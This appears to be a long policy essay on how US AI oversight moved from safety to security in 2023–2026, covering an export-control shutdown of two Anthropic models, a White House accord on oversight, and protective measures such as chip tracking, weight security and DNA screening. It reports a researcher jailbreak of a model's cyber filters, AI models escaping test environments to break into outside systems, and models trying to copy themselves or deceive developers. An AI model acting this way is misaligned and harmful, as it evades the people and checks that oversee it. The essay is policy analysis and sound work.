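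For most of 2026, the Chinese government did more to block H200 sales than anyone in Washington. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, but it could change its mind as quickly as Trump did. If the defence bill passes in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell chips could expire in mid-2028. By then Nvidia should be selling at least one newer generation, and a president who wanted to sell Blackwells to China could describe them as old technology.

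## What happened when oversight of AI models became a security matter?

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump repealed the main federal rule requiring AI developers to report on their most powerful models. Less than 17 months later, his Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models, and the company shut the models down for everyone. The administration had rejected safety as a reason for oversight, but it used much stronger powers when the reason was security. However, it used those powers to deal with hacking, and its measures on loss of control since then have all been voluntary.

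### A duty to report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is roughly what 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do in three months. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their red teaming.

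The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. The order covered models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, by carrying out powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. The last example is a form of loss of control, so a rule based on defence law briefly included the long-term aim.

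The reporting duty probably achieved little. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office. Few if any models released by then had reached the threshold, so companies would mostly have been reporting their plans.

Trump had campaigned on repealing the order. His party's platform complained that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, a charge that fits the order's passages on discrimination better than its reporting duty. Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025, including the reporting duty, which might have attracted less hostility in a separate order. The Defense Production Act allowed a president to impose the duty but did not require the next one to keep it.

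### Two institutes change their names

The government bodies that test AI models survived under new names. Britain created a task force in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

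| Body | Stated remit | Money and staff | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Misuse, loss of control, and social harms such as bias and misinformation | £100 million to start | Free testing software, tests of American models before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Misuse, including a new team on crime, and loss of control, but not bias or free speech | About £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | Further model tests, including whether models can copy themselves |
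| US AI Safety Institute | Tests and guidelines for safe AI | About $10 million in its first year, a small staff | Draft guidelines on misuse, joint tests with Britain |
| CAISI | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and resistance to burdensome foreign regulation | Up to $10 million for 2026, after the institute's director had left | Assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's |

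In Britain, research on loss of control continued and probably grew. In July 2025 the institute and its partners started a £15 million fund for alignment research. There is less evidence of such work in the United States, where CAISI's stated priorities did not include loss of control. However, the White House, in its AI Action Plan, asked the Defense Department's research agency to work with CAISI on methods for understanding and controlling AI systems.

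*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) suggests why a new name might have helped. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship". By calling the work security, a government could keep studying weapons and runaway models while dropping the subjects that provoked this reaction. Kraus does not attribute the whole change to Trump, since France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose AI in 2023, partly to protect its start-up Mistral.

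The British institute is therefore one of the better examples of a long-term aim surviving inside a security programme. But people who worry about biased AI lost a public research programme, and they have less reason to support the institute if a later government wants to close it.

Neither institute could force a company to cooperate. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

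### A voluntary scheme for skilled hackers

Security officials gained a stronger reason to test models in April 2026. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, so good at finding software flaws that the company thought a wide release too risky. Anthropic shared the model with only a limited group of companies and institutions, according to Fortune (2026).

The White House then drafted an order on advanced AI, and Anthropic says it worked closely with officials on the approach. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Industry representatives had also argued that a longer review period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

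The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme that works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
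2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run power grids or banks and could use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before criminals do.

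The order also states that nothing in this scheme authorises a compulsory licence for releasing AI models.

The Congressional Research Service identified several possible gaps. Developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. Federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would also become a target for spies. The order provided no new money.

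Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme. On 9 September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. Outsiders could not check whether the threshold was sensible or find out which companies had agreed to take part.

The new scheme improved on the 2023 reporting duty by letting officials test the models themselves, but it used a narrower definition of which models were covered. A model that was good at deceiving its developers but only average at hacking could have met the 2023 definition but would not meet the 2026 one. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of an apparent shift from safety, in the sense of giving AI systems human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

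Three days later, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which came closer to the older concern. It directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI quickly, but also to ensure that their systems were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Armies have their own reasons to avoid software that disobeys orders, so the memorandum gives security officials a present interest in some of the same research as people worried about loss of control, at least for the systems their agencies buy.

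### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Order 14409. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, has filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Their report reached the government. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not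 Peace Treaty* (2026).

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has regularly sent such notices to chip companies about Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. This one applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

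Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave this risk as the reason in the letter, a copy of which Reuters obtained.

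Mayer Brown, also a law firm, found the department's interpretation new in three respects:

- **The model itself.** Earlier rules had covered a model's weights. This letter seemed to treat the model as controlled technology, without identifying the other controlled items it was necessary for making or using, as the legal definition of technology requires.
- **Remote use.** Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that using software in this way, without receiving its technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.
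- **Every country.** The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries of concern, yet the letter required a licence for a Canadian as well as for a Russian.

Anthropic could not quickly and reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. One customer, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties asked in a letter for the order's legal and factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

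### How the order ended

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

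In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them. It offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would tell the government quickly about serious ways to bypass its filters. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic passed those to an older model.

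The government treated OpenAI similarly, but more mildly. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not optimal. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, concluded that the United States was operating "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models while officially denying it. This seems right as a description of June 2026, since the two companies could not release their best models freely without the government's agreement. But a normal licensing system would include published standards and a right of appeal.

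### Was it security, retaliation or a wish granted?

Several facts suggest that the security concern was real. By Anthropic's account, Mythos was better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. The warning came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that would lose money if the company suffered. Officials spent hours on the phone with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, before they acted. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks, who normally opposes AI regulation, supported the order. The request to OpenAI suggests officials were worried about a type of model, not just one company.

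The evidence that this particular flaw was dangerous is much weaker. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. One of the models it tested was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that foreign spies could use anyway. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also said that CAISI had tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon had found a gap in Fable's filters but had not shown that it gave attackers anything new.

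The order also fitted the department's legal powers better than it fitted the danger. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign spy could. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept selling the unrepaired model to any US citizen.

People who suspected retaliation pointed to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When contract talks broke down early in 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed in June that one part of the government now considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government to use, while another considered its models too dangerous for foreigners. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*,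 an official complained about the company's "recklessness", which also sounds partly personal.

However, a government that mainly wanted to punish Anthropic would probably have kept the controls for more than 18 days. It would also have asked for more than early access and cooperation, which the company was already largely providing. American officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

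Some critics thought Anthropic was getting what it had asked for. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* notes that the company had long lobbied for strict export controls and urged Washington to treat AI as a matter of national security. Anthropic had also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government used that power without such a process. The critics' view does not explain why officials acted on 12 June, since nobody suggests they were trying to help Anthropic. It may help explain why they used export law, which people in AI policy had for years presented as the natural way to keep advanced AI from China.

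The evidence best fits the interpretation that officials had a real worry but handled it badly, partly because they already distrusted the company. This interpretation could be wrong, since officials have never published their technical evidence. Even if it is right, their discretion is a problem. A company is less likely to report the next flaw if it thinks an honest report could get a model taken off the market at a few hours' notice and without explanation.

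The order also made American models look unreliable. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. Kahn reports that customers began to consider open-weight models as a fallback, and that the best of these were Chinese. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. If many customers switched, the order would have moved some of the world's AI use beyond the reach of any government test.

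### The White House Accord

Over the summer, AI models broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta reported that their models had also reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

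On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
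2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer goes well beyond Order 14409. It applies during training, before a model has any customers, and it mentions alignment. When a model breaks out of its test environment, any intelligence official can understand that as a security breach. It is also a small example of the loss of control that safety researchers have warned about. After a summer of such breaches, officials no longer had to accept a theory about the distant future to want companies to control their models.

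But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord does leave room to turn its measures into law eventually.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to the dates below. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

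| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping its promises |

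These commitments are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses the first dates, which is an improvement on September. The later commitments are weaker. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for having any standards, and Stan notes that no date is set for finishing an audit. The accord sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board, which might read a worrying report in February, release the model anyway and still meet every commitment.

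### Did security succeed where safety had failed?

The federal measures differ in whether companies had to obey them and whether they covered loss of control.

| Measure | Compulsory? | Covers loss of control? | What it provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Reports on training plans, security and tests |
| NIST agreements, 2024 | No | Not specifically | Access to two companies' models |
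| Order 14409, June 2026 | No | No | Up to 30 days of early access, for cyber tests |
| Anthropic directive, June 2026 | Yes | No | A shutdown of two models for 18 days |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | In part | Company teams, auditors and board reviews |

The reporting duty was the only compulsory measure that was partly about loss of control, and it lasted less than 15 months. Security concerns made officials willing to intervene, but they used compulsion to restrict foreign access to a hacking tool and asked for voluntary commitments on models that escape their test environments.

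The comparison is somewhat unfair to the safety route, because the 2023 duty lost its protection through an election. That duty also relied on a defence law, so it was already partly a security measure. Safety arguments also produced binding rules elsewhere. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, including some that involve loss of control. The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply a month earlier, and its code of practice lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. Advocates needed the security route mainly in Washington, under a president who disliked the safety route.

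The security route did show that a government can get a frontier model off the market in an evening. This should be useful to anyone who thinks a dangerous system might one day need to be stopped quickly. But the June order controlled only who could use the models. It did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or its American staff from running Fable and Mythos inside the company. A system that had escaped its developers' control could do a great deal of harm there even if it had no foreign customers.

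The accord's controls apply inside the company, which makes them more relevant to loss of control than anything in the June order. Their weakness is that the government's interest depends on incidents that look like hacking. A model that deceives its developers about its goals may not alarm the director of national intelligence the way one that breaks into a hospital's computers does. External auditors will look for such deception only if a company asks them to.

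## Which other security measures also serve long-term safety?

Export controls changed direction when officials with different aims took over, and the same could happen to most security measures. Such a change matters least for screening DNA orders, which blocks a dangerous purchase whoever the buyer is. It matters most for location checks on chips, because a government can use the results to catch smugglers, monitor a treaty or put pressure on an ally. Protecting model weights and limiting military AI fall in between.

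### Finding a chip with several servers

One timed signal shows only that a chip is inside a circle around a server, and the circle may be thousands of kilometres wide. A working system would therefore use several servers and find the area where their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this idea by checking one machine's reply times against 11 false locations around the world. The timings ruled out nine of the false locations and were consistent with the true one.

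A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look further away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. However, reply times vary between networks, so the checker has to accept replies as slow as the slowest honest chip's, and a smuggler can exploit this slack. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to run the checks over mobile phone networks, each millisecond of slack lets a smuggler hide a chip about 100 kilometres further away on a fibre cable. If honest replies take between three and eight milliseconds, the five milliseconds of slack let a smuggler hide a chip about 500 kilometres further away.

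The check also fails if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity, since a computer in Malaysia could then pose as a chip that is in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security issue. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) suggests recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. This method correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

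A check with these faults can still be useful against smugglers, because physical inspections have faults too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Timed signals are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

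The tracking requirement in the December 2026 defence bill leaves much to the Commerce Department's discretion. Rehman points out that the committee's version of the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for if they came at regular intervals. It also lets the department decide whether to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which a future treaty would need more than anything else in the bill.

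Some chip tracking may happen even if the bill fails. Nvidia announced new export-control programmes on 30 November, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Faisal reports that Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for government audits.

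### Could the same tools verify a treaty?

Scher and Thiergart examine three tasks: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not training a forbidden model, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine.

The second task is much harder. The draft treaty that Scher later wrote with other colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed, a typical rate for training, does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of that size therefore takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which a data centre with 5,000 chips could supply in six days. To rule out such a run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the data centre's time, and location checks don't show how any of that time was used.

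Scher and Thiergart suggest several ways to fill this gap. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both countries trust, though building such computers would be difficult. Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only slow links to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data in or out, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a large model. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not have to see anyone's code.

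A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could control which other chips it connects to, or save parts of its memory for inspectors. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

Export enforcement gives officials little reason to fund ways of checking what chips are used for, because a smuggled chip is illegal whatever its use. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres may give them more reason, since it is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models there, and enforcing it requires some knowledge of what customers do with the chips.

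Treaty inspectors would also face stronger opponents than smugglers. For export controls, a check only needs to make smuggling unprofitable, but a country that wanted to cheat on a treaty could assign an intelligence agency to defeat the same check. Using the equipment for export controls can show whether it works and what it costs, but not whether it could withstand a determined state.

### Would foreign buyers trust these chips?

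In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing proposals in Congress for chip tracking. Buyers in friendly countries also have reason to worry, particularly since Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not stop a company from adding such a feature or a later law from requiring one.

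Some researchers want chips that do more than report their location. IAPS suggested that regulators might one day lock noncompliant chips remotely. *5G CATS* proposes giving each chip a short-lived permit to compute, so that a chip that missed a check would stop working until it passed another. These features would be valuable to anyone who might need to halt a dangerous AI system, but foreign customers fear them. A policy without them would be easier for those customers to accept but less useful for long-term safety.

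*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its own position and proves that it is in a permitted area without revealing where. This design would protect a customer's privacy, but it would not protect the customer from a government that later redrew the permitted area. A treaty would therefore probably need hardware that neither side could change alone.

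### Protecting model weights

A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but the finished weights fit on a few ordinary disks. A thief who copied them would get a frontier model without the chips used to train it. Companies want to protect their investment, and security officials don't want China or Russia to have the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should usually stop.

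| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and company insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine work |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

The RAND researchers recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, giving fewer people access, and protecting the weights even while the model is running. They thought the highest level of security would take years of further work and help from the government's security agencies.

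A company can also limit how much data leaves its secure systems, which slows theft because model weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. If no more than 10 gigabytes of unexplained data can leave each day, stealing the whole model takes 100 days, which gives staff time to notice.

The same limit applies to a model that tries to copy itself to outside computers. A company that guards against dishonest employees also has to decide what its AI agents can access, since many agents now work inside its systems. This is an unusually direct way for a security measure to help prevent loss of control. Security also helps less directly, because a company that pauses to fix a dangerous model gains little if a rival has already stolen the model and keeps running it. Scher and Thiergart add that strong weight security and export controls might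 let the United States govern frontier AI by domestic law for a while, without an international agreement.

Legal requirements to secure model weights are much weaker than the shared interest in securing them would suggest. The 2023 reporting duty covered the protection of weights, but it ended with the rest of Biden's order. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models. Neither set a minimum level of security. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it aimed mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers and did not promise to stop the most capable states.

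Secrecy can also be dangerous. If only a few people may use a company's best model, few can notice if it behaves badly or report managers who misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of the many soldiers and officials that coups have required. Restricting access to the model's weights would help such a group keep its advantage.

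Advocates of weight security can reply that a company can secure its model's weights without hiding what the model can do. Outside testers can question a model without receiving its weights, and the company can publish their results. This is right in principle, but governments tend to classify more than they need to. For example, the hacking tests under Trump's June 2026 order are classified. Advocates would do well to ask for a law that combines stronger security with outside testing and whistleblower protection.

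### Screening orders for DNA

In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. Many biologists buy DNA this way because it is quicker than making their own. They send a company the sequence of chemical letters they want, and the company makes it.

A company that screens its orders goes through these steps:

1. Software compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
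2. An expert looks at any close match, since many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company refuses the order and may report it to the authorities.

Buyers can try to evade screening by ordering short pieces of DNA and joining them later. American guidance from 2023 therefore recommended that companies check stretches of 50 DNA letters, down from 200, by October 2026.

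Biden and Trump both supported screening, yet its legal basis kept changing.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The health department updated its voluntary guidance. Biden's AI order told agencies to make federally funded researchers buy from companies that screen. |
| April 2024 | The White House science office published the rules for doing so, to take effect a year later. |
| January 2025 | Trump repealed Biden's order. |
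| May 2025 | Trump told the science office to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. It missed the deadline. |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan called for compulsory screening by the suppliers of federally funded institutions. |
| Early 2026 | Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make DNA companies screen by law. |

All the rules before that bill applied through research grants, so they would not have bound a company that sold only to private customers. Hardly anyone opposed screening, but few people in government would suffer if it came a year late, and other proxy goals could face similar delays.

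Screening DNA orders reduces several dangers because it does not depend on why someone wants the DNA. It can block an order from a terrorist, or from a careless student whose laboratory isn't equipped to handle part of a dangerous virus. It could also obstruct an AI system that had escaped human control and was trying to start a pandemic. The AI could design a virus and write a convincing email, but it would still need someone to make the DNA. The company could refuse the order without knowing that an AI had placed it or believing that an AI could have such a goal.

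Screening is still easy to evade. With the FBI's approval, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. One of the researchers, Kevin Esvelt, had helped found a nonprofit that offers better screening software, but that does not explain why so many companies filled the orders. AI may make evasion even easier. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them.

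Both results support improving the screening more than abandoning it. After software makers updated their products in response to Microsoft's work, the products caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins that seemed most likely to function. Someone who could keep trying would eventually get an order through, so companies also need to tell each other about suspicious customers, as the AI Action Plan proposed. Laboratory machines that print DNA leave another gap unless their makers build screening into them.

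A larger limitation is that DNA screening addresses only AI catastrophes that involve ordering DNA. It would not stop a system from taking over by hacking computers or manipulating people.

### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

Many governments want limits on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, mainly to protect civilians and avoid accidental wars. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, argued in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) that such limits would also prepare the world to govern general AI (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do).

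Aguirre saw the same dangers in autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Each side in an arms race neglects safety for fear of falling behind, although such races are "very easy to lose, but very difficult to win". Both technologies can also behave in ways their makers did not expect. Existing bodies that discuss AI usually leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they do not learn how to deal with armies. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons offered the easiest chance to learn, because they were unpopular with the public and AI researchers, and few companies yet profited from them.

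He also made an argument that does not depend on precedent. He estimated that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 billion and 7 billion people, and cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of one in the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 (1 billion × 0.5% × 10%) and about 140 million (7 billion × 20% × 10%). The tenth is only an illustration, but it shows that even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war could outweigh the soldiers' lives that robots might save.

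Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) reports that after eight years they had found almost no common ground and barely agreed to meet for ten more days. The UN secretary-general then called for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging progress, but the United States and Russia voted against it. At the end of 2026, no treaty was in force.

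Trager argues that arms control rarely happens when it would limit the powerful. Countries gave up biological and chemical weapons partly because the strongest ones had better weapons, but they expect autonomous weapons to become more useful. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* therefore advises donors to put less effort into a binding ban and more into confidence-building measures between the few states most likely to use the weapons.

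### Nuclear command

In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a security measure that also serves long-term safety. The United States, Britain and France had already said this, but China had not. A month later, an American defence law stated as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

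This commitment serves long-term safety even if it sets no precedent, because an AI system that escaped control could do less damage if it had no way to launch a missile. But neither country can check the other's compliance, and Russia has made no such agreement with the United States. Human control can also be merely formal. A president with six minutes to decide may accept a computer's analysis of the radar data without questioning it. Founders Pledge lists this tendency to trust machines, called automation bias, among the neglected risks of military AI.

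### Does the precedent carry over?

One of Aguirre's readers doubted that a weapons treaty would serve long-term safety. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that someone would first build general AI for science or profit, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. He also feared that a weak treaty would use up the goodwill that governments needed for a better one. Another reader objected that Aguirre's organisation had not shown that any particular law would do more good than harm.

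Aguirre conceded that his argument would matter less if private companies developed general AI without much military involvement. He still preferred to prepare for several possibilities, and expected one agreement to make the next easier. Private companies have led development since then, though governments now treat their models as security matters.

The UN talks have so far given more support to the doubters. If governments can't agree to limit a weapon that most of them say they dislike, they will probably find it harder to limit a technology that also promises economic growth and medical discoveries. Diplomats may still have learned something about definitions and inspections from the talks, but a long public failure can convince people that such agreements are impossible.

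### What if someone else ran them?

One way to test how much each measure depends on its operators' motives is to imagine that a government takes over all of them and cares only about staying ahead of its rivals. Nuclear command has its own row in the table because the result for it differs from the result for autonomous weapons.

| Measure | What would still reduce long-term risk | What the government might do instead |
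|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Almost all of it | Spy on foreign laboratories' orders |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Most of it, while leaders fear an accidental war | Secretly rely on AI for faster decisions |
| Weight security | Barriers to theft and escape | Hide a dangerous model from outside testers |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Little, unless rivals could detect cheating | Sign the treaty and cheat |
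| Chip location checks | The equipment and the records | Cut off rivals and put pressure on allies |

DNA screening serves long-term safety best because the company reduces the risk each time it refuses a dangerous order, with no further decision needed from an official. Safeguards on nuclear command depend more on motives, but leaders of very different kinds share the relevant motive, since even a ruthless government does not want a computer error to start a war that would destroy it.

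Knowing a chip's location reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race". An official who agreed with him would gladly collect the location data but would not want to use it to slow American developers. The optional register matters because a later government could use the same records for a treaty.

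The measures that depend least on motives may not be the most important. DNA screening would do nothing to stop a company from building an AI system it could not control. Chip controls might prevent this, but any tool strong enough to halt a dangerous training run would also give its owner power over everyone who needs the chips.

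## Does arguing from national security speed up the AI race?

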